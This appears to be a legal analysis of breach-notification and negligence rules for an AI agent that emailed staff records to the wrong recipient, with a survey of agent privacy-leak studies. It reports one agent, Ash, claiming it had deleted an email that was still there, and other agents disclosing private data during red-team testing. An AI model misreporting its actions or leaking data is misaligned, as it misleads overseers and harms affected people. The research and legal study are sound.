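If an agent was allowed to read a file but not to send it to anyone, and disclosed the file anyway, the deployer could argue that there was no unauthorised access because the agent was allowed to open it. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument under computer crime law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.

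The argument doesn't transfer well to breach notification, because California's duty to notify depends on whether the person who acquired the data was authorised, and the recruitment agency was not. European guidance supports the same conclusion. In one EDPB case, an employee copied client contacts that he was allowed to use for his job, and later used them for his own business. The EDPB treated this as a breach of confidentiality that the company should report to the regulator.

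Whether a disclosure was authorised is harder to decide if the deployer gave no instruction about sending. Olejnik, for example, describes an agent that published a security firm's internal analysis, and the agent apparently had access to the material and the ability to publish. A deployer might say that it had left the choice to the agent, so whatever the agent sent was authorised. HIPAA avoids this problem because its privacy rules determine which disclosures are allowed, whatever the hospital told its software. Under the FTC's rule, authorisation has to come from the individual.

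The GDPR and the state laws do not specify whose authorisation counts. A court should reject the deployer's argument under these laws too, because otherwise the deployers that gave their agents the fewest instructions would have the fewest breaches to report. The court could settle the point by ruling that authority to choose attachments does not include authority to disclose protected data to a stranger.

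### The retailer's Californian and German staff

The retailer must notify the 800 Californian staff. California's list of protected data includes names combined with social security numbers, the copy was readable, and the agency had no authority to receive it. The retailer's only serious argument is that nobody at the agency opened the folder, but the retailer doesn't know whether that is true. The records were in the agency's mailbox for nine days, so it is reasonable to believe that the agency acquired them. A sincere promise to delete them would not change this, though proof that the email never reached the mailbox might.

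Notification also has a cost. Because the breach exposed social security numbers and the retailer was its source, the notice must offer any identity-theft protection services free for at least 12 months. There seems to be no published ruling on whether an unopened attachment has been "acquired". A California appeals court decision would settle the question, but guidance from the attorney general would be quicker.

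For the 400 German staff, the email is clearly a breach under the GDPR, although California's list covers bank details only when they come with an access code. The retailer should report it to the regulator. The retailer may be able to trust the agency, but in the EDPB's example the data concerned two dozen people and included no bank details, and the recipient raised the alarm immediately. Here the data concerns 400 people and the agency has confirmed nothing. The AI agent's apology would help only if it asked the agency to delete the folder, and even then it would help less because nobody followed it up for nine days.

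It is less clear whether the retailer must also tell the German staff. A fraudster can sometimes set up a direct debit with little more than a name and an account number, but in the EU the account holder can generally dispute an unauthorised payment for up to 13 months. If the agency confirms in writing that nobody opened the folder and that no copy remains, including in any AI tool that reads its email, the risk is probably not high. If the agency can't confirm this, or has forwarded the email, the retailer should tell the staff. If the retailer decides not to, the regulator can order it to. The EDPB could make such decisions easier by adding a case to Guidelines 01/2021 in which an AI agent sends staff records to a regular supplier and nobody notices for several days.

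## Who must notify, and when the time limit starts

The retailer has to tell its own staff about the email, even if a court later decides that the model or the connector caused the leak. Breach-notification laws put that duty on the organisation responsible for the data, and suppliers normally report only to that organisation.

### From supplier to customer to regulator

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The EDPB advises processors not to wait until they know how serious the breach is, because judging the risk is the controller's job. The controller must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware. It can send an incomplete report and add to it later, but must give reasons if the report is late. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the controller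 to tell them too, but sets no deadline in hours.

US state laws work much the same way. A business that "owns or licenses" personal information must notify the affected residents, while a business that only "maintains" the information must tell the owner or licensee. If a payroll company leaked the retailer's records, it would tell the retailer, and the retailer would write to its staff.

This chain suits a failure in the supplier's own system, because the supplier is likely to notice first. Asana told its customers about the MCP bug 12 days after finding it. The EDPB considers a controller generally aware of a breach once its processor has informed it, so a European customer's 72 hours would have started only when Asana told it. Asana may have needed some of the 12 days to work out whose data was at risk, but the EDPB recommends that processors notify controllers promptly and send details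 later.

The chain is much less useful when an agent makes the mistake. To the connector's vendor, the retailer's email looked like any other message with an attachment, and the developer's servers had generated an ordinary tool call. Neither company had a reason to examine either one, so no supplier was likely to warn the retailer, which had to discover the leak itself.

The main time limits in December 2026 are:

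| Law | Who tells whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, EU and UK | Processor tells controller | Without undue delay |
| | Controller tells regulator, unless a risk is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible |
| | Controller tells people at high risk | Without undue delay |
| EU proposal, not yet law | Controller tells regulator, only if a high risk is likely | 96 hours from awareness |
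| California | Holder tells owner | Immediately after discovery |
| | Owner tells residents | 30 calendar days from discovery or notification of the breach |
| | Owner tells attorney general, if more than 500 residents | 15 calendar days after telling residents |
| New York | Holder tells owner | Immediately after discovery |
| | Owner tells residents | 30 days from discovery |
| | Owner tells attorney general and other state agencies | No separate limit, but without delaying notice to residents |
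| HIPAA | Contractor tells healthcare organisation | No later than 60 days from discovery |
| | Organisation tells patients | No later than 60 days from discovery |
| | Organisation tells health department | With the patients' notice if 500 or more people; otherwise within 60 days of the year's end |
| FTC health rule | Company tells consumers, and the FTC if 500 or more people | No later than 60 days from discovery |
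| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed company tells investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |

Both HIPAA and the FTC rule also forbid unreasonable delay, so a hospital that has all the facts within a week can't wait until day 60. California lets a business take longer than 30 days if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach or restore its systems. New York removed a similar allowance when it introduced its own 30-day limit in December 2024.

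### Accidents and the SEC

Item 1.05 requires companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. The rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that puts the systems or the information in them at risk. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it explained that an accidental occurrence is also unauthorised. It gave the example of a company that accidentally exposes customer data, which would have to consider whether the exposure was material even with no sign of malice.

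An agent's misdirected email can therefore count as a cybersecurity incident. The four days run from when the company decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay. A leak of 1,200 staff records would rarely matter to investors in a large retailer, but a leaked file on an unannounced merger could, and the definition covers information of any kind. The rule may not last, since the SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists a request to rescind Item 1.05.

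### The European proposal

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would raise the threshold for notifying the regulator and extend the deadline. LexBlog (2025) reports that the deadline would increase from 72 to 96 hours and that the EDPB would prepare a common template for the reports. According to the slides of *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported the higher threshold and longer deadline in February 2026.

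Diario Sabemos reports that the member states' negotiating text also sets a 96-hour limit. The Commission wanted reports to go to a single EU portal, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) says the member states prefer an entry point in each country. The limit remains 72 hours until the Parliament and the member states agree on a final text. The UK's version of the GDPR will keep its 72-hour limit whatever the EU decides.

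The extra day probably matters less than the threshold. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the longer deadline to make "very little difference for most companies", because first reports are brief and the details follow later. The law firm Taylor Wessing calls the threshold a significant change. Under the new threshold, the retailer might not have to report the exposure of its German staff's bank details if the recruitment agency confirmed in writing that it had deleted everything without reading it.

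### When an organisation "knows"

Nearly all of these limits start when an organisation becomes aware of a breach or discovers it. The EDPB treats a controller as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. After a first hint of a breach, the controller may investigate briefly before the 72 hours start. In one EDPB example, a controller is clearly aware once an outsider reports accidentally receiving a customer's data and provides evidence.

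If the agency had written to the retailer's personnel manager on the second day, the time limit would have started that day. But the first message about the mistake was the AI agent's apology, which no employee read until nine days after the leak.

If a human clerk had sent the folder and apologised an hour later, US agency law would probably treat the retailer as knowing about the disclosure from the time of the apology, even if the clerk had not told a manager. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal has notice of a fact its agent knows if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The rule does not apply when the agent acts against the principal's interests, for example by hiding a theft they committed. Without the general rule, a company could avoid notice of its problems by discouraging staff from reporting them.

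The health rules are narrower on this point. HIPAA treats a hospital as knowing what its workforce and agents know, except for "the person committing the breach". The FTC's rule has the same exception. If a hospital clerk caused a breach, the clerk's own knowledge of it would not by itself start the 60 days, but a colleague's would.

An AI agent is not a person under the Restatement, so section 5.03 doesn't directly apply to it. A regulator could argue by analogy from *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995), decided by the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand. Two of Meridian's investment managers had used its funds to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling the board. The law required Meridian to disclose the stake as soon as it knew about it. Lord Hoffmann held that the managers' knowledge counted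 as Meridian's, because otherwise a company would benefit if its board paid as little attention as possible. The same reasoning applies to a company that lets software run its mailbox and never checks it.

The managers knew what they were doing, but in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what a trader knew when its software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and expected, because the software only followed fixed rules. That approach would favour the retailer, because whoever set up its agent knew nothing of this email, but a language model doesn't follow fixed rules in the same way. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have realised on learning of the trades. Similarly, a reasonable employee who read the apology would have realised something had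 gone wrong.

### One hour or nine days

On the tool view, the apology is a record in the retailer's system, and the retailer would say that nobody had read it. It could add that language models sometimes apologise for mistakes they haven't made, so the message did not establish a breach with reasonable certainty. The second argument is weak, because anyone who read the apology could have checked the sent folder in a minute.

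The start date matters much more in Germany than in California. Suppose the agent sent the folder and its apology on a Monday morning, and an employee noticed on Wednesday of the following week. If the retailer knew of the breach once the agent apologised, its 72 hours in Germany ended that Thursday, six days before any person noticed. If it knew only once the employee noticed, it had until that Saturday. In California, the retailer would still have about 21 of its 30 days left when the employee noticed, even if the time limit started with the apology. A prompt retailer would therefore comply either way.

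The second date seems the better reading of when a company becomes "aware" of a breach under the GDPR. A report has to describe the breach and its likely consequences, so someone must first have understood it. But a company with no monitoring would then get more time than one whose filter raised an alert within minutes. European law and US health law partly address this by considering what the organisation should have noticed. The EDPB expects controllers to have measures that let them detect a breach promptly. HIPAA treats a hospital as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known about it with reasonable diligence.

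The Irish data protection regulator applied similar reasoning to Twitter in December 2020. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private tweets public. Twitter's US company, the processor, had concluded by 3 January 2019 that the bug might be a reportable breach. Its staff did not follow the internal procedure, so Twitter's Irish company, the controller, heard only on 7 January. It reported the breach the next day. The regulator decided that the controller should have been aware by 3 January at the latest and fined it €450,000 for reporting late and keeping poor records.

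A German regulator could use that decision against the retailer but would not have to follow it. The cases differ because people at Twitter's processor had understood the problem, whereas only software had processed the retailer's email. The retailer would be in more trouble if the agency had replied, "You have sent us your staff files", to a mailbox that only the agent read, because a company that uses software to receive its email can hardly say that the email never arrived.

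No court or regulator seems to have decided when an AI agent's own message starts a time limit. A cautious deployer would count from the message and make sure that a person also sees any outgoing email that apologizes for a wrong attachment.

### Evidence held by another party

The retailer could find the apology in its own outbox, but to learn what else happened, it might need the context window from the company that supplied the agent, the delivery record from the email vendor, and the agency's record of who opened the attachment. Article 28 of the GDPR requires processors to help controllers meet their notification duties. But the agency is not a processor, and US state laws give the retailer less help, so the retailer would depend on contracts and goodwill. A supplier may also have deleted its logs by the time anyone asks, which is one reason for proposals to make suppliers keep and share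 them.

An organisation may not know that it has anything to ask about. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of tests that measure how well its models can break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been given simulated targets, but a configuration error let them reach the internet. These intrusions during testing differ from an office agent's misdirected email, but they illustrate how long an affected organisation can remain unaware.

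The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and notified those affected on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both cases the party that caused the incident held the main record and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. If the data included personal records, the affected organisations' own duties to notify would probably have started with Anthropic's message, perhaps three months after the intrusion.

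A deployer is usually better placed than those organisations, because the agent runs on the deployer's account and the deployer can read its own sent mail. A small business that buys a finished agent as a service and sees only a chat window is closer to those organisations' position. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, advises law firms to decide before an incident how long to keep records of what an AI tool did, and to find out how their notification time limits would run. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that customers' contracts should require notice of incidents that begin in a supplier's environment and reach the customer's.

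Public authorities can demand the evidence without a contract. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California's issued one on 30 September. A business whose staff folder has leaked normally has no such power unless it goes to court, and the deadlines for notifying its staff will have passed long before a court orders anything.

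### Incident reporting under AI and product laws

Developers and manufacturers have separate duties to report certain incidents to governments. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for disasters and security flaws, so an ordinary leak will seldom trigger them. A report made under these rules does not replace a breach notice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The listed incidents are:

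- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk

Sending a payroll file to the wrong mailbox is not one of these. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours but addresses the same kind of danger.

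The EU's AI Act might require some developers to report a leak. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident includes an AI malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so a leak that infringed the GDPR might count as a serious incident. The Commission's code of practice gives these developers 15 days to make a first report of this type of incident.

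On a broad reading, a developer would have to report every careless email that its model helped to write. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 on the neighbouring Article 73 would instead confine the category to significant, large-scale interference with rights. The retailer's case, with 400 German staff affected, would fall well short of that threshold, but a fault that made one model send patients' records to strangers across hundreds of hospitals could meet it.

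Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and gives them up to 15 days in most cases to report a serious incident. An agent that only sends invoices is not on the Act's high-risk list. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes that an amendment of June 2026 sets fixed application dates, and Article 73 has little effect until the high-risk rules apply. Deployers must also inform the provider of a serious incident, but only for high-risk systems. The retailer therefore need not tell the developer that its model ignored an instruction, so the developer, which is best able to correct the fault, may never learn of it.

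The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to affect a tool vendor. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of two kinds of problem, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026). The first is a vulnerability that an attacker is actively exploiting, which excludes accidents. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, which doesn't have to involve an attacker. If a connector attaches the wrong folder because the agent chose it, that is not such an incident. A bug that made the connector ignore its folder restrictions might count, because it damages the product's ability to keep important data confidential.

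In that case, one leak could lead several companies to file reports. In *Four clocks, one incident*, which is mainly about medical software, Chatzitheodorou warns that authorities may judge every later filing against the first. A vendor that blames the agent in its 24-hour warning and finds the bug two days later will have to explain the change to both its customers and the authorities.

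## What counts as reasonable security for an agent that sometimes leaks

Even after sending breach notices, the deployer may face a negligence claim or a regulator's investigation. Its liability will usually depend on whether its precautions were reasonable, so it matters which precautions reduce leaks and who could have taken them. Researchers have begun to test precautions by giving agents ordinary tasks and counting the leaks.

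### Experiments on accidental leaks

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of six agents, each with its own email account, long-term memory and wide control over its own computer. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the twenty researchers who interacted with the agents tried to trick them, but the agents also disclosed some information without being tricked. One researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret. Ash did not reveal the password, but it did reveal that a secret existed. The next day, when its owner asked it to post about the previous day, Ash described the episode at length on a social network for AI agents. Another agent gave out its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting.

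Ash also reported that it had deleted the email containing the password, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox. A deployer should therefore check the mailbox itself before telling a regulator that its agent has deleted something. The study is good evidence that such failures happen, but the researchers were looking for examples and did not estimate how often they occur. They also did not test whether a better model, better instructions or narrower permissions would have helped.

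*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and more controlled experiment, did measure leak rates. It gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. Each task came with a chat or notes that included private facts the task did not require. For example, an agent approving a code change also saw that a colleague would soon be away. GPT-4o mini leaked private facts in 46% of tasks, GPT-4o in 36% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. Most leaks came from tasks that involved writing a long text, such as a forum post.

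The models were much better at answering questions about privacy than at keeping information private. GPT-4o mini scored 89% on whether it was acceptable to share a given fact, but kept the facts private in only 54% of the tasks. A deployer therefore learns little about what its agent will send by asking the model, or its supplier, whether the model understands confidentiality.

Those models date from 2024. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 more recent agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a status update based on a to-do list. The agents leaked in 68% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of the cases it attempted and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%. Both completed most of the tasks. Opus did worse when it had to operate the apps itself, leaking in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output.

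*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, uses models from the second half of 2026. It ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks involving email, calendars, chat and other business applications. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background check. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, 32.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 94.4%. The agent software also made a difference, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. On average, the agents disclosed social security numbers 29% of the time and personal preferences 85% of the time.

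Guo and colleagues also ran every task five times. Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46% of tasks, so an agent that passes a test once may fail the same test later.

### Memory and conversations between agents

An agent that keeps notes can leak a secret that no single note contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme. If the user later asks for a packing list, the agent could mention the counselling, although nobody told it about that directly.

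The researchers wrote 288 cases of this kind and tested six memory systems with a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B. They told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. It still stated the whole secret in 6% to 14% of cases when the memory system supplied up to five stored items, and in 23% when the model saw the full history. Giving the model less of the history therefore reduced the leaks. The results may not carry over to stronger models, but they show a weakness in the common precaution of labeling files one by one as confidential or not, which would miss a secret that emerges only when files are combined.

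Sharing a memory between several people's agents improves their work but also increases leaks. *PiSAs* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol. Using shared and private memory together raised the completeness of the agents' work by 14 to 25 percentage points. It also raised the rate at which information became visible to people with no right to see it from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

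Agents also leak information when they talk to each other. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between pairs of small and medium-sized open-weight models, based on 4,410 combinations of two users and a task. One model disclosed about three times as much over six turns as in one, while another disclosed no more. Telling the agents to complete the task at all costs raised leakage by 39% on average.

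### What reduced the leaks

The agent's instructions are the easiest thing for a deployer to change, and two further studies tested how much this helps. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which the agent found both facts the recipient needed and facts the recipient should not see. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) measured how often agents collected private data outside the scope of the task, whether or not they passed it on. The table compares agents with and without instructions to protect private information.

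| Study | Model | What the figure counts | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | GPT-4o | Tasks with a leak | 36% | 9% |
| Goel and Gurevych | Average of three | Attempted tasks with a leak | 52% | 16–19% |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Tasks with a leak | 28% | 21–22% |
| *PrivacyPeek* | GPT-5.1 | Collection of out-of-scope data | 21% | 12% |

Instructions reduced leaks in every study, but by very different amounts, and never eliminated them. Goel and Gurevych tested one instruction that told agents, before writing anything, to name the recipient and state what that person may properly see. Agents given this instruction leaked less and completed more tasks. In the study by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5's caution made it withhold useful information, and it passed on only 81% to 85% of what the recipient needed, down from 93%. Its leak rate nearly doubled when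 users demanded thoroughness and listed sources for it to consult, which busy managers often do.

Choosing a different model can affect leaks more than changing the instructions, but more capable models don't reliably leak less. Fu and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, possibly because the smaller ones overlooked the sensitive details. Developers could probably do more to prevent leaks during training. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that cut the share of private details a small model wrongly disclosed at least once over 48 tasks from about 26% to under 5%.

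Narrower permissions are more dependable because an agent can't leak a file it never opens. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes a similar control for an agent's memory. A program checks each stored item before the model sees it, and passes it on only if everyone in the current conversation was also present when the agent recorded it. No forbidden item got through in 79 simulated scenarios. That result follows from the rule itself and is little evidence of how useful the agent would be, since the rule also withholds facts that people properly learned elsewhere. The rule doesn't cover emails the agent sends to people outside the conversation, but a deployer could extend it by treating the recipients as present.

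Filtering at the end of the process worked badly. Goel and Gurevych had a second model censor the agents' drafts, which cut leaks from 38% to 10% but also cut task completion from 63% to 23%. The filter had no information about what the recipient needed, so it removed much of that too.

These experiments suggest that the deployer usually has the most ways to prevent a leak, if the tool vendor offers narrow enough settings. But deployers can't choose a model that leaks less unless someone publishes comparable results across models.

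### The duty to protect data

US courts disagree about whether holding someone's data creates the duty of care that a negligence claim requires. *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) arose after thieves stole the names, social security numbers and bank details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pittsburgh hospital group. The employees alleged that UPMC had required them to provide the data and then stored it without adequate encryption, firewalls or authentication. Pennsylvania's highest court let the claim proceed, holding that an employer that collects and stores such data on an internet-connected system must take reasonable care to protect it, and that the thieves' crime did not remove this duty. The same reasoning should apply to an employer that connects its staff files to an AI agent, because the employer's own act again creates the risk.

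Georgia's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case much closer to an agent's mistake. In *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), a state employee accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the social security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. The court rejected the negligence claim because it found no general duty in Georgia law to protect such information from accidental disclosure. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), a federal appeals court read that decision narrowly and allowed a former employee to sue after a hack.

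California's Civil Code requires businesses to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices" suited to the information they hold. About half the states have similar laws, but most don't define "reasonable." New York's law is more detailed. It calls for a business to assess the risks in its software and data handling, test its main controls and adjust its security when the business changes, which presumably includes connecting an AI agent to the company's files. Massachusetts regulations are more specific still and require businesses to restrict access to personal records to people who need them for their jobs.

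### The FTC and the limits of "reasonable"

The FTC polices data security through its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. One of its first cases involved an accidental disclosure by the drug maker Eli Lilly. In 2001 a Lilly employee used a new computer program to email people who had signed up for reminders about Prozac, an antidepressant. The message showed every recipient the addresses of all 669 subscribers. The FTC alleged that Lilly had promised confidentiality but had not trained or supervised the employee properly or tested the program before using it. It did not claim that the mistake alone broke the law. Lilly settled in 2002. The same omissions would count against a deployer that let an untested agent write to its customers.

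*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) limits what the FTC can order. The billing manager at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, which exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. A federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be an unfair practice, but it threw out the order for not specifying what LabMD had to do or stop doing. The court thought that no judge could fairly punish the company for disobeying such an order.

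Since *LabMD*, the FTC has written more specific orders. An order about an AI agent would have to name measures, such as blocking the agent's access to folders it does not need or holding outgoing attachments for approval. The decision binds only the federal courts in three southern states, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national retailer could bring its case there. *LabMD* does not stop a court from judging past conduct by whether it was reasonable.

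### Safe harbours

Some states protect businesses that can show they took security seriously, usually by following a written programme based on a recognised framework such as those of NIST, the US standards agency. The laws in force in December 2026 include:

| State | Who can use it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Businesses with a qualifying programme | A defence to tort claims that poor security caused a data breach |
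| Iowa | Businesses with a qualifying programme | A similar defence |
| Utah | Businesses with a qualifying programme | A similar defence, unless the business had actual notice of the threat and did not act in reasonable time |
| Connecticut | Businesses with a qualifying programme | No punitive damages, unless the business was grossly negligent or worse |
| Texas | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees and a qualifying programme | No punitive damages |
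| Tennessee | Private businesses, with no programme required | No liability in class actions, unless the business was grossly negligent or worse |

These laws would probably not have helped the retailer with stores in California and Germany. California has no such safe harbour. The usual frameworks also call for least privilege, meaning each account gets only the access it needs, and a business whose invoicing agent could open every staff record would struggle to show it had followed that principle. Lawmakers also wrote these laws with hackers in mind. Ohio's covers "unauthorized access to and acquisition of" data, so it is uncertain whether it applies to an email that the business itself sent, as it is under many notification laws.

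### Article 32 and two European rulings

Under Article 32 of the GDPR, controllers and processors may consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people when choosing security measures appropriate to the risk. The article expressly includes accidental disclosure among the risks. It also calls for regular testing of the measures, which for an agent should mean running each test more than once.

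In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, attackers had published data on more than six million people after breaching Bulgaria's tax agency. The Court of Justice held that the breach did not by itself show that the agency's security was inadequate, but the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate. National courts had to examine those measures in substance. An expert's report is not always necessary and may not be enough. The ruling on proof also applies to accidental disclosures.

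Six weeks later the court applied similar reasoning in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), case C-687/21. A customer had bought a household appliance on credit in a German shop, but staff gave it to another customer who had jumped the queue, together with papers showing the buyer's address, employer, income and bank details. Staff recovered everything within about half an hour. The court held that the mistaken handover was not enough to prove inadequate security. But it noted that such a mistake can result from negligence or poor organisation, and the shop still had to prove that its measures were appropriate.

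A controller whose agent leaks something therefore loses if it cannot produce evidence of its safeguards. In a US negligence claim, by contrast, the claimant normally has to prove carelessness. If the retailer had deleted its agent's logs and never recorded any tests, the missing evidence would help the 400 German staff but might make it hard for the 800 Californians to prove their case. As with *juris*, UK courts need not follow either ruling.

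*MediaMarktSaturn* also gives a deployer less reassurance than it gives a shop. The shop could blame one clerk's mistake. An agent handles every message with the same model, settings and permissions, so a leak may reveal a fault in how the deployer organised the work. The deployer could answer that the same agent can handle a task correctly four times and leak on the fifth, as Guo and colleagues confirmed in repeated runs. But a controller that knows its agent is inconsistent has a stronger reason to add a check that does not depend on the model.

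The EU's AI Act adds little for most office agents, because its security requirements cover only high-risk systems and will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system type. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act does not adequately address agents that move personal data between settings.

### When a check is worth its cost

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

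Suppose an agent sends 20,000 messages a year, two of them leak secrets, and each leak costs $150,000. The expected loss is $300,000 a year. The deployer could pay a clerk to check the 2,000 messages with attachments, which would prevent 70% of the loss, or to check every message, which would prevent 80%. Each check takes about five minutes and costs $3, at $36 an hour for the clerk.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Loss prevented | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented |
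|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check messages with attachments | $6,000 | $210,000 | $6,000 | $210,000 |
| Check all messages | $60,000 | $240,000 | $54,000 | $30,000 |

Checking messages with attachments is clearly required, since it costs $6,000 and prevents $210,000 of loss. Extending the check to all other messages costs another $54,000 and prevents only another $30,000, so a reasonable deployer need not pay for it. Checking everything would cost $60,000 and prevent $240,000 of loss, but most of that benefit comes from checking the attachments. A $3 check prevents an average of $105 of loss on a message with an attachment and about $1.67 on any other message.

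The deployer would have to check the other 18,000 messages if software could do it just as well for less than $1.67 each. It would also have to check them if each leak cost more than $270,000, as it might at a hospital or a firm handling mergers.

Taking one precaution does not excuse a deployer from taking another cheap one. Suppose that $90,000 of loss remains after the attachment check, and that closing unnecessary folders would cost $2,000 and prevent 60% of that loss, or $54,000. A deployer that checked attachments but left every folder open would still be negligent if a leak came through an open folder.

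A deployer that did both would still have occasional leaks. It would not be liable to the victims in negligence, but it might still have to pay if courts treated an agent like an employee. To recover, the victims would also have to prove a loss that the law compensates.

The formula is hard to use, and juries usually decide what a careful person would have done without calculating anything. But the same factors appear in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, in Article 32 and in the FTC's test for unfairness, which weighs injury to consumers against the benefits of a practice. The loss should include harm to staff, customers and suppliers as well as the deployer's own costs, although Article 32 covers only harm to people and would exclude the supplier's price list. The 70% is also a guess. A clerk who approves each email in ten seconds costs less than $3 a message but may catch very little, so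 a court should look at how the clerk worked.

A deployer cannot defend itself merely by showing that few businesses check their agents' attachments. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

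### Do published leak rates make a leak foreseeable?

Published experiments help claimants prove foreseeability because they show that leaks happen during ordinary tasks, with current models and without an attacker. A large company with a security department can hardly claim in December 2026 that it had never heard of the problem. Expecting a small shop to read research papers is less reasonable, so a claimant suing one would do better to rely on a regulator's guidance or a warning from the supplier.

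But a published leak rate should not be used as the P in Hand's formula. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked, and used a model to write instructions likely to make the agents disclose too much. Goel and Gurevych also searched for difficult cases, and say that their figures are useful for ranking agents, not for estimating risk in real use. A claimant who told a jury that a third of the retailer's emails leak would be misusing this evidence. The studies also compared agents with each other, so they do not show whether a human clerk would have done better.

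A deployer that wants a realistic leak rate has to test its own agent, and measuring rare leaks takes many messages. If 300 test messages produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. The agent in the example leaks once in 10,000 messages, and ruling out a higher rate than that would take about 30,000 messages without a leak. Most small deployers cannot run that many tests, but a developer or a large supplier could, and could share the results with its customers.

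Testing also creates evidence against whoever does it. Under Utah's safe harbour, a business that finds its agent leaking and does nothing may lose its defence, and similar results in a developer's files would support a claim for failure to warn. Avoiding tests for this reason would still be a poor strategy in Europe, where the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate, and a risky one in the US, where courts also consider what a careful business would have found out.

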